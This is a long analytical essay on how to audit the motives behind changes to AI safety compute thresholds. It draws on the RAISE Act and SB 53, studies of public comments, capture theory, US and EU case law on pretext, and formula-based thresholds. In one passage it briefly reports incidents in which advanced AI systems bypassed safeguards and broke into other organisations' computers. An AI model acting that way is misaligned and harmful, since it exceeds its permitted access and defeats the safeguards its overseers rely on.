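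Rewording easily defeats the method. If the legislator in the example had written "any company whose yearly turnover exceeds $500 million", the overlap would be zero, although the rule would be almost the same. The method also produces false alarms because drafters reuse standard legal phrases, so a match on "in the preceding calendar year" is almost no evidence of copying. A match on an unusual definition or a typing error is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain any other way.

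A high percentage of matching text can also distract from the few words that matter most. The San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions in New York's amendment matched California's text by about 95%, but it did not explain how it measured this. The important change to incident reporting used only 12 lines from California's law. A threshold is even shorter, so two bills could match by 99% and still cover different companies.

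An auditor also needs every version of the text, because comparing only the first and last can lead the auditor to blame the wrong person. Cooley, for example, attributes the loss of the RAISE Act's independent audits to the amendment Hochul negotiated. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that an earlier amendment had already removed the third-party audit requirement. If MultiState is right, the removal is not evidence of what Hochul wanted.

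Nobody disputes where New York's new wording came from, but it is less clear who shaped California's. The San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists objected to early versions of SB 53. Late amendments then reduced its fines, loosened its reporting requirements and removed third-party audits. When the newspaper asked for records of the sponsor's contacts with the industry, the sponsor did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. Without a company's draft to compare with the bill, the source of the changes can't be traced further.

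Hochul could therefore have been sincere about consistency and still have enacted what lobbyists wanted, because they had already obtained it in California. An auditor who looked only at motives in New York would miss this. Companies were divided over SB 53, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as an industry text. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, had spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it.

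### What studies of public comments have found

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. The European Commission also normally asks for feedback on a draft delegated act, so a change to the EU's compute threshold should leave a similar record. Researchers have used such records to study whether companies get what they ask for.

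The well-known study *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. It compared what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, but not towards what other groups wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

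*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies on both sides. Some support a business advantage, but large computer-based studies found only weak links between requests and final rules. The method could partly explain the difference, because software may miss a small change in wording that a human reader would recognise as a major concession.

Agencies sometimes help outsiders by naming the comments they considered, but a study by Love, which Tran and colleagues describe, suggests that a citation is not a reliable sign of influence. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they did this to build a record they could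 defend in court.

Even a real change after a company's comment may reflect useful information rather than pressure, as may have happened with the growers who commented on pesticides. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

Critics worry that AI companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on them. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI that had led to some government response. A docket is the file an agency keeps on a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed mass mailings, very short submissions and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

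Businesses cited less than most other organisations. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, but those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

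Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry controls what regulators know through public comments alone. They did not measure whether any comment changed a decision. If a company described its private test results without citing a source, the study would have counted this as no evidence, though it might impress an agency more than a dozen articles.

Companies also exert influence in ways that leave fewer records to count. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are experts' opinions about a system, so they can help an auditor decide where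 to look but cannot establish what happened in any one decision.

Counting submissions alone can mislead, as New York's RAISE Act shows. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators about the bill supported it. The legislature passed the bill, in line with those letters, but the governor then replaced it in negotiations that most of the letter-writers had no access to.

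### What it takes to prove capture

People often call a case like New York's regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has steered its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, says people make this claim too easily. A rule can match an industry's wishes because the industry was right, or because officials reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

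In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter sets out what a convincing claim of capture needs. The accuser should first state what policy would have served the public interest, in a form that evidence could disprove, and then show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. There must also be evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

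In the RAISE Act case, the industry's intentions and actions are well documented, but the public interest is harder to agree on. A model doesn't become safer because its developer has little revenue, which is a strong argument against the new threshold. In the threshold's favor, companies can comply more easily when two states have the same rules, and small companies may struggle with heavy duties. An accuser could test the claim that the change harmed the public by counting the models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers have less than $500 million in revenue. The public has lost little from this part of the amendment if there are hardly any such models, but the loss is serious if there are many and some have dangerous capabilities.

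Causation is the weakest part of the case for industry influence. California already had a law, the federal government was threatening state laws that differed from one another, and Hochul wanted to sign something. The threshold might have been the same for those reasons, without any advertisements or donations. Nobody outside her office can yet rule that out, so the public evidence makes industry influence likely but does not meet Carpenter's standard for the threshold itself.

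### When safety rules would help established companies

A company can gain from stricter rules, although people usually suspect companies of lobbying for weaker ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists' sincere support gave politicians a respectable reason to back the laws.

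In 1977 the US Congress in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. But according to *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981), eastern producers of high-sulfur coal supported the requirement because it removed their western competitors' main advantage.

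AI safety rules could work similarly because some compliance costs do not depend much on a company's size. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. Also, according to the findings in New York's amendment, the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring them by law would cost those developers little extra.

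In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower development of advanced AI. He also asked for an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could work out safety measures together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. Reuters journalists Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that Mistral and others accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance.

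stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch* gives more of the argument. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that the companies at the top of the class wanted to make everyone behind them slow down so that they could stay there. Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, objected to a handful of large companies deciding what was dangerous while asking for an exemption from competition law. Daniel Abbou, who runs Germany's AI industry association, thought the Americans lacked the computing capacity to keep up their pace.

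There are good replies to this. The warnings followed several incidents in which advanced AI systems had bypassed safeguards and broken into other organisations' computers, so the companies had a safety reason independent of their market position. The German government rejected a halt to development but said it took the warnings very seriously and proposed international cooperation on oversight. A slowdown would also cost the leading companies some of the sales they expect from better models, although they would lose less than it seems if Abbou's theory is right.

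Mistral also has an interest, since it is trying to catch up and a higher EU threshold like the one France and Germany requested could reduce its duties. In November 2026 its chief executive was still urging European leaders to move faster, and AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that the company saw the American appeals as a tactic to consolidate a technological lead. As with Anthropic's warning, Mistral's interest is a reason to check the accusation, but it does not make the accusation false.

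The details of a proposed threshold would be a better test of motives than either side's statements. The German report noted that nobody had yet made clear how capable a model must be for a slowdown to apply to it. Suppose the leading American companies train models with 10^27 FLOP and a European competitor uses 10^26. A pause on training runs above 10^27 would let the European company increase its compute tenfold and catch up, while a pause on runs above 10^25 would leave it permanently behind. If the leaders asked for the lower threshold, they would need to show that models well below their own were dangerous. Lescure's objection would mostly disappear if they asked for the higher one.

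Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against the simplest charge, that it wanted to burden start-ups. The law spares developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, so a company with that aim would have had little reason to endorse it. Anthropic could still have wanted to impose costs on competitors of its own size, or to head off a stricter law. Records of what it asked for in its $200,000 lobbying effort would help to distinguish these possibilities.

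Companies can also use safety to argue for less regulation. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge on how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might argue that the state need not require a testing programme because the developer already has its own. An auditor therefore has to look at the wording a company asked for, since its talk of safety does not show whether it wants a threshold raised or lowered.

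## What courts can examine

Judges usually ask whether a decision was lawful and sensibly explained, and avoid asking whether the officials believed their own explanation. They can make officials hand over their files, which could expose a false reason, and can cancel their decisions. But they look into motives only in certain kinds of case, and many changes to AI thresholds would never come before them.

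### The ordinary rule in the United States

When someone challenges a US agency's decision, the court judges it on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court established this in SEC v. Chenery (1943), where it refused to let the Securities and Exchange Commission defend an order on grounds it had not relied on when issuing it. The agency then issued the same order with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947, so a challenger who wins this way may get only a better explanation for the same decision.

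The judge normally looks only at the administrative record, the documents on which the agency based its decision. Agencies often leave internal deliberations out of the record. In the mercury case, the EPA left two model runs out of the public file, so a judge relying on that file would not have known they existed.

Courts test an agency's reasons mainly under Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), which requires the agency to have examined the relevant data and drawn a rational connection between the facts and its choice. In 1981 the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, as part of a package of relief for American carmakers. The road safety agency's stated reason was that most manufacturers would install automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might not improve safety much. The Court ruled against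 the agency for not considering a requirement to install airbags. The justices did not have to decide whether the administration had really wanted to save the industry money.

This resembles an auditor's comparison of a stated reason with the technical data, but judges defer to the agency more than an auditor would. In 1982 the same agency lowered the speed at which a car's bumpers had to prevent damage from 5 to 2.5 miles an hour. A federal appeals court upheld the change. Thorlin (2021) points out in *Can Agencies Lie?* that the court, in the same ruling, mocked part of the agency's analysis as the work of "someone who had not the slightest idea what he was talking about".

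Judges are also reluctant to let anyone question officials about their thinking. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court said that a lower court should not have allowed lawyers to ask the agriculture secretary how he had set fees at the Kansas City stockyards. Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), a case about a highway through a Memphis park, allowed an exception for cases with a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". A challenger therefore needs good evidence of a hidden motive before questioning the officials who could best prove it.

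### The census question

The exception mattered in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had advised against the question and predicted a 5.1% fall in responses from noncitizen households. States with many noncitizens stood to lose federal money and seats in Congress, and 18 states joined the lawsuits against Ross.

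The first file the government gave the court supported Ross's account. It included the Justice Department's letter of December 2017 and the Bureau's analyses. The government then added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the file must be incomplete. The judge accepted this, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

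Those pages and the later testimony showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that voting rights were a reason. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office without success. The Justice Department's civil rights division took an interest only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter it sent. When the Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

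The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to Ross's department. A different majority held that adding the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence Ross had. His decision would therefore have survived if he had believed his explanation. The hypothetical technology minister is in a similar position, because the tests were sound but played no part in the decision.

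The Court kept this kind of review narrow. It saw nothing wrong with a secretary taking office with a policy in mind, sounding out other departments and asking lawyers to find a legal basis for it. Judges may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, or overturn a policy "solely because it might have been influenced by political considerations". Ross lost because the evidence as a whole showed that the only reason he gave had hardly influenced his decision.

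A more careful official could probably have avoided this. Suppose a US agency raised a compute threshold mainly to cut developers' costs, but also gave a little weight to scientists' advice about the models. If it cited only the advice, its reason would be incomplete but not contrived, and the census ruling would probably not apply. The ruling covers purely pretextual reasons, but not most decisions made from mixed motives.

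The Court did not establish what Ross's real reason was. The trial judge had found only that it was unrelated to voting rights. The administration could have tried again with another explanation, but the census forms were due at the printer, and it gave up in July 2019.

### Whether an adequate reason is enough

Four justices objected to the ruling on pretext. Clarence Thomas, writing for three of them, pointed out that the Court had never before cancelled an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that political opponents would use claims of pretext to subject officials to endless demands for documents and testimony.

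Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, argues against the ruling with a hypothetical. A broadcasting regulator bans shirtless men from television and gives rational evidence that such scenes harm children. Documents then show that it wanted to please the president by appealing to conservative Christian voters. Murray would uphold the ban because the agency had the power to impose it and gave a reason that would satisfy any court, and because the law on judicial review contains no express rule against pretext.

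Murray would still let judges use pretext as evidence that an agency relied on something the law forbids it to consider, but they could overturn the decision only if the agency had done so. American courts treat job discrimination similarly. An employer's false explanation for a dismissal strengthens the inference that the real reason was, for example, race, but the lie itself is not the offence. Murray also warns that a ban on pretext encourages agencies to deceive more skilfully. After the census case, for example, an official might avoid writing "find the best rationale" in an e-mail.

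Thorlin accepts that pretext has a democratic use. Presidents promise voters particular changes, and an agency that must justify them in technical language will sometimes give a reason that nobody in the White House cared about. Before 2019, courts in effect tolerated this. But Congress gives agencies power because of their expertise, and Thorlin thinks they abuse that power when they invent expert reasons for political choices. He proposes that an agency caught doing so should lose the benefit of the doubt that courts normally give it, and face stricter review if it issues the same rule again. Otherwise, the agency might only need to put together a more convincing record for the same rule.

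Thorlin's argument is more persuasive for AI thresholds, because officials who give a safety reason are also telling the public what the models can do. Other governments may copy the new threshold, and developers may relax their own precautions because of it. Murray is right that a sound reason makes the threshold defensible. But if officials would have ignored alarming test results, nobody should treat their announcement as evidence that they weighed the risk.

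Courts seem to have rarely used the census ruling, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have struck down another agency decision as contrived. Some of the clearest later findings of pretext have come in free speech disputes, where different tests apply. In September 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had cut Harvard University's research funding in retaliation for its resistance to government demands, and had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen". The government appealed.

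### Two tests from constitutional cases

Judges look harder at motives when someone claims that the government violated a constitutional right. Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court listed the kinds of evidence that could show a discriminatory purpose, and an auditor can adapt that list to changes in AI safety thresholds.

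| Evidence on the Court's list | What it could be in a threshold case |
|---|---|
| The decision falls more heavily on one group | A new threshold exempts one company's models |
| The history of earlier decisions | The ministry has repeatedly changed rules to suit that company |
| The sequence of events just before the decision | The change follows a threat to move a laboratory abroad |
| Departures from the usual procedure | Officials skip the normal expert consultation |
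| A result that the usual criteria would not support | The ministry's own measure of risk points to another number |
| Statements, minutes and reports from the time | An e-mail asks staff for a reason to justify the number |

None of these is proof. In Arlington Heights itself, the challengers lost. The refusal affected minority residents more, but the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and followed its normal procedure.

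The other test comes from Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977). An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, who had told a radio station about a new staff dress code. The board also cited obscene gestures he had made at students. The Supreme Court said that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial factor in the decision. The board could then win by proving that it would have made the same decision even if he had not spoken to the station. Without this second step, protected speech could save the job of an employee whom the board would have let go anyway.

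Courts can ask whether the government would have made the same decision without an improper consideration. Once the challenger has shown that such a consideration contributed, the burden of proof moves to the government, which has the files. If the minister would have raised the threshold because of the tests alone, the decision stands even if there was also an improper reason.

A court would not apply either test merely because a company lobbied or a government wanted to save money, since neither lobbying nor saving money violates anyone's constitutional rights. It would apply them if officials set a threshold to punish a developer for criticising them.

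### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American courts examined a claim of that kind in 2026, though it did not concern a threshold. The government had given a security reason for acting against an AI developer, and the developer said the reason was false.

In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude as a product essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using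 its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military had installed it, which the government no longer defended.

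Lin also compared the stated fear of sabotage with the department's other conduct. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, when restrictions on Claude's use were already in place. It had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential a few days before he called it a danger. Afterwards, his department kept negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She found unlawful retaliation against free speech, and held that the designation was arbitrary and broke the statute.

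A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, because Hegseth had acted in response to the failure of the contract talks. It also held that this statute did not require malicious intent.

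Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

The two courts differed partly because they applied different statutes, but they also reached different conclusions about motive from largely the same events. The appeals court's conclusion implies that Hegseth would have designated a company that refused his terms even if the company had said nothing in public. That is plausible, since he made the threat in a private meeting about the terms. But a refusal explains only why the department might want another supplier. It does not explain Lin's strongest evidence, which was that officials who feared sabotage were still trying to sign a contract.

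The appeals court was also more cautious about interfering. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A government that justified a new threshold with secret intelligence about AI-assisted attacks could expect similar deference from many judges.

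Both rulings stood in November 2026. Anthropic's win under one statute did not lift the restrictions under the other, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

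### When the law rules out cost

A hidden wish to save money usually does not make a decision unlawful, because most laws let officials consider cost. That changes when a law forbids them from considering it. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants at the level needed to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), which concerned limits on ozone and fine particles, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency may not consider the cost of meeting these limits when setting them.

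Industry groups had suggested that the EPA was secretly considering costs. The Court answered that proof of this would be a ground for cancelling the limits. Even Murray's approach would allow this, because this part of the Act forbids considering cost. An auditor should therefore read the statute before searching for motives, since the statute can determine whether an e-mail about saving companies money is harmless or decisive.

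A government can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving a limit unchanged. In September 2011, President Barack Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit it had drafted. He openly cited the burden of regulation on a recovering economy and added that the agency would review the limit again in 2013 anyway. The old limit stayed in place, so courts had no new one to cancel.

The EU AI Act falls between these two kinds of law, because Article 51 neither lists cost as a ground for changing the compute threshold nor expressly excludes it. A challenger could argue, as in Whitman, that legislators who name the grounds for a change have ruled out the others. The European Commission could reply that the Act's general aims include support for innovation.

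### What EU courts would ask

The Commission has to state reasons for its legal acts. For a general rule such as a threshold, it need only describe the situation that led to the rule and what the rule is meant to achieve. On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a "manifest error of assessment". They check that the evidence is accurate and complete enough to support the conclusion, but leave the choice between defensible conclusions to the Commission.

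Companies have won under this test without having to prove a bad motive. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act that classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected causes of cancer when inhaled. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the scientific assessment behind it used an unsuitable figure for the particles' density in evaluating a key rat study. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2025, almost six years after the act was adopted.

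EU law has a rule about motive, called misuse of powers. A court can annul an act if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that an institution adopted it exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one, or to evade a procedure in the treaties. Challengers seldom succeed, but a Council official named Giuffrida did in 1976, after losing an internal competition for a post. The Court of Justice annulled the winner's appointment because the Council had held the competition only to give that person the post, which the Council had more or less admitted.

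Suppose the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and cited the state of the art, but mainly wanted to cut European developers' costs. This would in principle be a misuse of powers. But the technical case for 10^26 is respectable, so a challenger would need evidence such as an instruction from a commissioner's office to find a technical argument for a number already chosen to save companies money.

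Even that might fail if officials could show they cared about costs and the state of the art about equally. A consideration can be an actual motive without being the main purpose, so the EU rule misses some decisions that an auditor would call cost-driven.

A change with a weak technical justification would be easier to challenge. If the Commission chose 3 × 10^25 FLOP and could not explain why, a court could annul the act for a manifest error or inadequate reasons without considering who benefited. If the Commission openly gave competitiveness as its only reason, a challenger could argue that Article 51 does not permit a change on that ground.

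A court might also be able to act if the Commission did nothing. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission had missed a legal deadline, and the General Court rejected its argument that it first needed to study the effects of the criteria, including economic ones. The AI Act sets no deadline for updating the compute threshold, so a similar case would be harder to win even if Pinsent Masons is right that the Commission has a duty to keep the number current.

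### Which threshold changes can reach a court

Whether a court can examine the reasons for a new threshold depends largely on the legal form of the change.

| Change | What a court can examine |
|---|---|
| Delegated act by the European Commission | Legal power, reasons, manifest error and misuse of powers |
| Amendment of the AI Act by Parliament and Council | The same grounds, but judges give legislators much more freedom |
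| Rule by a US federal agency | The agency's reasons, normally on the administrative record |
| Rule by New York's new AI oversight office | The office's reasons, in the state's courts |
| Decree by South Korea's government | Whether the decree is lawful, when a case depends on it |
| Statute in California or New York | Mainly conflict with a constitution or federal law |
| Governor's veto | In practice, nothing about the reasons |
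| US presidential order | Whether the president had the power and respected the Constitution |

American judges generally do not strike down statutes because of legislators' motives. In United States v. O'Brien (1968), a man convicted of burning his draft card argued that Congress had banned the act to suppress protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the law on that ground, partly because a few members' speeches do not show why hundreds of others voted for it. The ordinary rules requiring agencies to give reasons do not apply to presidents, because the Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the president is not an agency.

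As a result, courts could not have examined the motives behind most American decisions on AI thresholds so far. Nobody could have asked a court whether Governor Newsom's objection to the threshold in SB 1047 was sincere, whether consistency with California was really why Governor Hochul wanted New York's thresholds changed, or why President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

Even if a court can review a decision, the challenger must have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. In US federal courts, this requires a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could remedy. A developer that takes on new duties under a lower threshold can easily show this. Someone who fears that a higher threshold will lead to a dangerous model has only a possible future injury, which depends on what a developer does next.

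In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously dismissed, for lack of standing, a challenge by doctors who opposed abortion to decisions that had made an abortion pill easier to obtain. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the pill, and the Court found that their other complaints did not give them standing. An AI safety group that objected to a looser threshold would face the same difficulty. A rival developer that still had to meet the old duties might do better, since American courts often accept harm from increased competition as an injury.

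In the EU, a company can challenge a delegated act if the act directly affects the company's legal position and needs no further measures to take effect. A developer newly above the compute threshold could probably meet this test. A campaign group almost certainly could not, and it is unclear whether a competitor could. Member states, the Council and Parliament do not have to show a personal stake.

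In 2022, the European Commission adopted a delegated act that let some gas and nuclear power count as sustainable investments. The act set a numerical limit on emissions from gas plants that critics thought far too generous. Austria had standing to challenge the act, although the General Court rejected its arguments in September 2025. René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, also sued, but the court dismissed his case without considering the merits because he lacked standing.

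Courts are therefore more open to complaints about tightening a threshold than about loosening one. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold to protect established developers, the smaller companies newly covered by it could sue. If the Commission raised the threshold to help Mistral, a safety group would probably have to persuade a government or another EU institution to bring the case, normally within two months of publication. France and Germany would be unlikely to do so, since they had asked for the change.

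## Rules that fix the grounds for a change in advance

A government can spare outsiders much of the work of inferring its motives by publishing, before it considers any particular change, the grounds on which it will move a threshold and the method it will use to calculate the new number. When it changes the threshold, outsiders can repeat the calculation. If they get the same number, the officials' private wishes matter much less, because the rule would have led to that number whatever they wanted. Otherwise, the officials have to explain why they departed from their own rule.

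American merger law uses such a rule. Companies must notify the government before completing mergers above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted that figure every year in line with gross national product, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. In 2021 it fell from $94 million to $92 million because the economy had shrunk during the pandemic. The formula determines these changes, so nobody needs to investigate the commissioners' motives for them.

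No official statistic measures how dangerous AI models are. A rule for AI thresholds therefore has to leave more to judgement or rely on a rough substitute, such as the size of the largest training run.

### A timetable and a list of grounds

Erben and colleagues, who advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, also suggest that the enforcement authority review it twice a year, with help from technical experts, to keep it up to date. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far algorithms have improved.

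A new threshold also has to last until the next review. The compute used for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or a little more than twofold every six months. A threshold of 10^26 in January would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 by July to keep covering the same number of leading models.

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. These non-binding forecasts are meant to help developers plan training runs, which typically take two to six months, but they would also help auditors. If the Commission had forecast 2 × 10^26 for July and then adopted 5 × 10^26, everyone would know how large a gap it had to explain.

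The study also describes the evidence that should support a change. If assessments of the covered models repeatedly find very little risk, the threshold is probably too low and the regulator should raise it. A Commission that followed this advice and cited low risk as its reason should be able to produce such assessments. If it had assessed hardly any models, that reason would look weak whatever its motive.

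The framework's main weakness is that its grounds can support opposite changes and have no fixed weights. Officials who wanted a higher threshold could emphasise their workload, those who wanted a lower one could emphasise better algorithms, and both would be following the framework. An auditor could catch a change made for an unlisted reason, but not selective use of the listed ones. The Commission could fix this by also publishing a target, such as covering the 20 most advanced models, and saying when other considerations may override it.

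Erben and colleagues recommend the half-yearly reviews in their summary, but in their chapter on updating they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Fixed dates allow developers to time their projects and disclosures around a review, and AI can change a lot between reviews. Continuous assessment would deal with both problems, but it would let officials choose when to act, so an auditor could no longer treat an oddly timed change as a departure from the rule.

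The AI Act would make a six-month cycle awkward because the three months allowed for Parliament or the Council to object could use up half of it.

### Tying the threshold to the largest model

A formula leaves officials less discretion. Erben and colleagues discuss one that would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. At the end of 2023, the largest run was Gemini Ultra's, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, would have raised it to 5 × 10^25 in July 2025. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8 × 10^25, fall between the two thresholds, so they would no longer have been covered, without any official deciding to release them.

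The number of models covered would also stay fairly steady, whereas the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 2025 and 2028 developers will release a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

But the formula gives the company with the largest model some control over everyone's duties. Suppose the five largest training runs used 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one developer then announces a run of 3 × 10^27. The table compares the formula with one that uses the median of the five largest runs.

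| Formula | Threshold before the announcement | Threshold after it |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| One tenth of the median of the five largest | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

Under the first formula, a single announcement raises the threshold sixfold. Only two of the five older models stay above it, and the three no longer covered may include some of the developer's own. The developer could also keep its largest run secret so that the threshold stays low and its smaller rivals still have duties. If the formula uses the median instead, the same announcement raises the threshold by only a third. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest using the overall trend in frontier training to make such a rule more robust.

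The rule should also name the source of its compute figures, because outside estimates of a model's compute can be wrong by a factor of two. The threshold after Grok 4 could therefore have been anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, and at the lower end it would still have covered GPT-4o. An official who could choose between two credible estimates would have regained some of the discretion that the formula was meant to remove.

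### Motives behind the formula

Officials can also choose a formula because they want the results it produces. A threshold tied to the largest training run moves with the frontier instead of staying at a fixed level of capability, so increasingly capable models fall below it. Erben and colleagues consider this the most serious drawback of such a rule.

The fraction matters as much as the principle. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company that the government wants to help has trained a model with 4 × 10^25, or 8% as much. A threshold of one tenth of the largest run exempts that model, but one twentieth covers it. If the government chooses one tenth, the frontier then grows tenfold and the company keeps pace at 8%, that one choice of fraction will also exempt a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the present American threshold.

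An auditor should therefore examine the adoption of a formula at least as closely as a change to a fixed number. Favouring one company is harder if legislators adopt the formula years before it takes effect, when they cannot know which company will be near the threshold. The delay protects less well against favours to a whole group, such as start-ups, because everyone can predict that start-ups will mostly be smaller than the leading companies.

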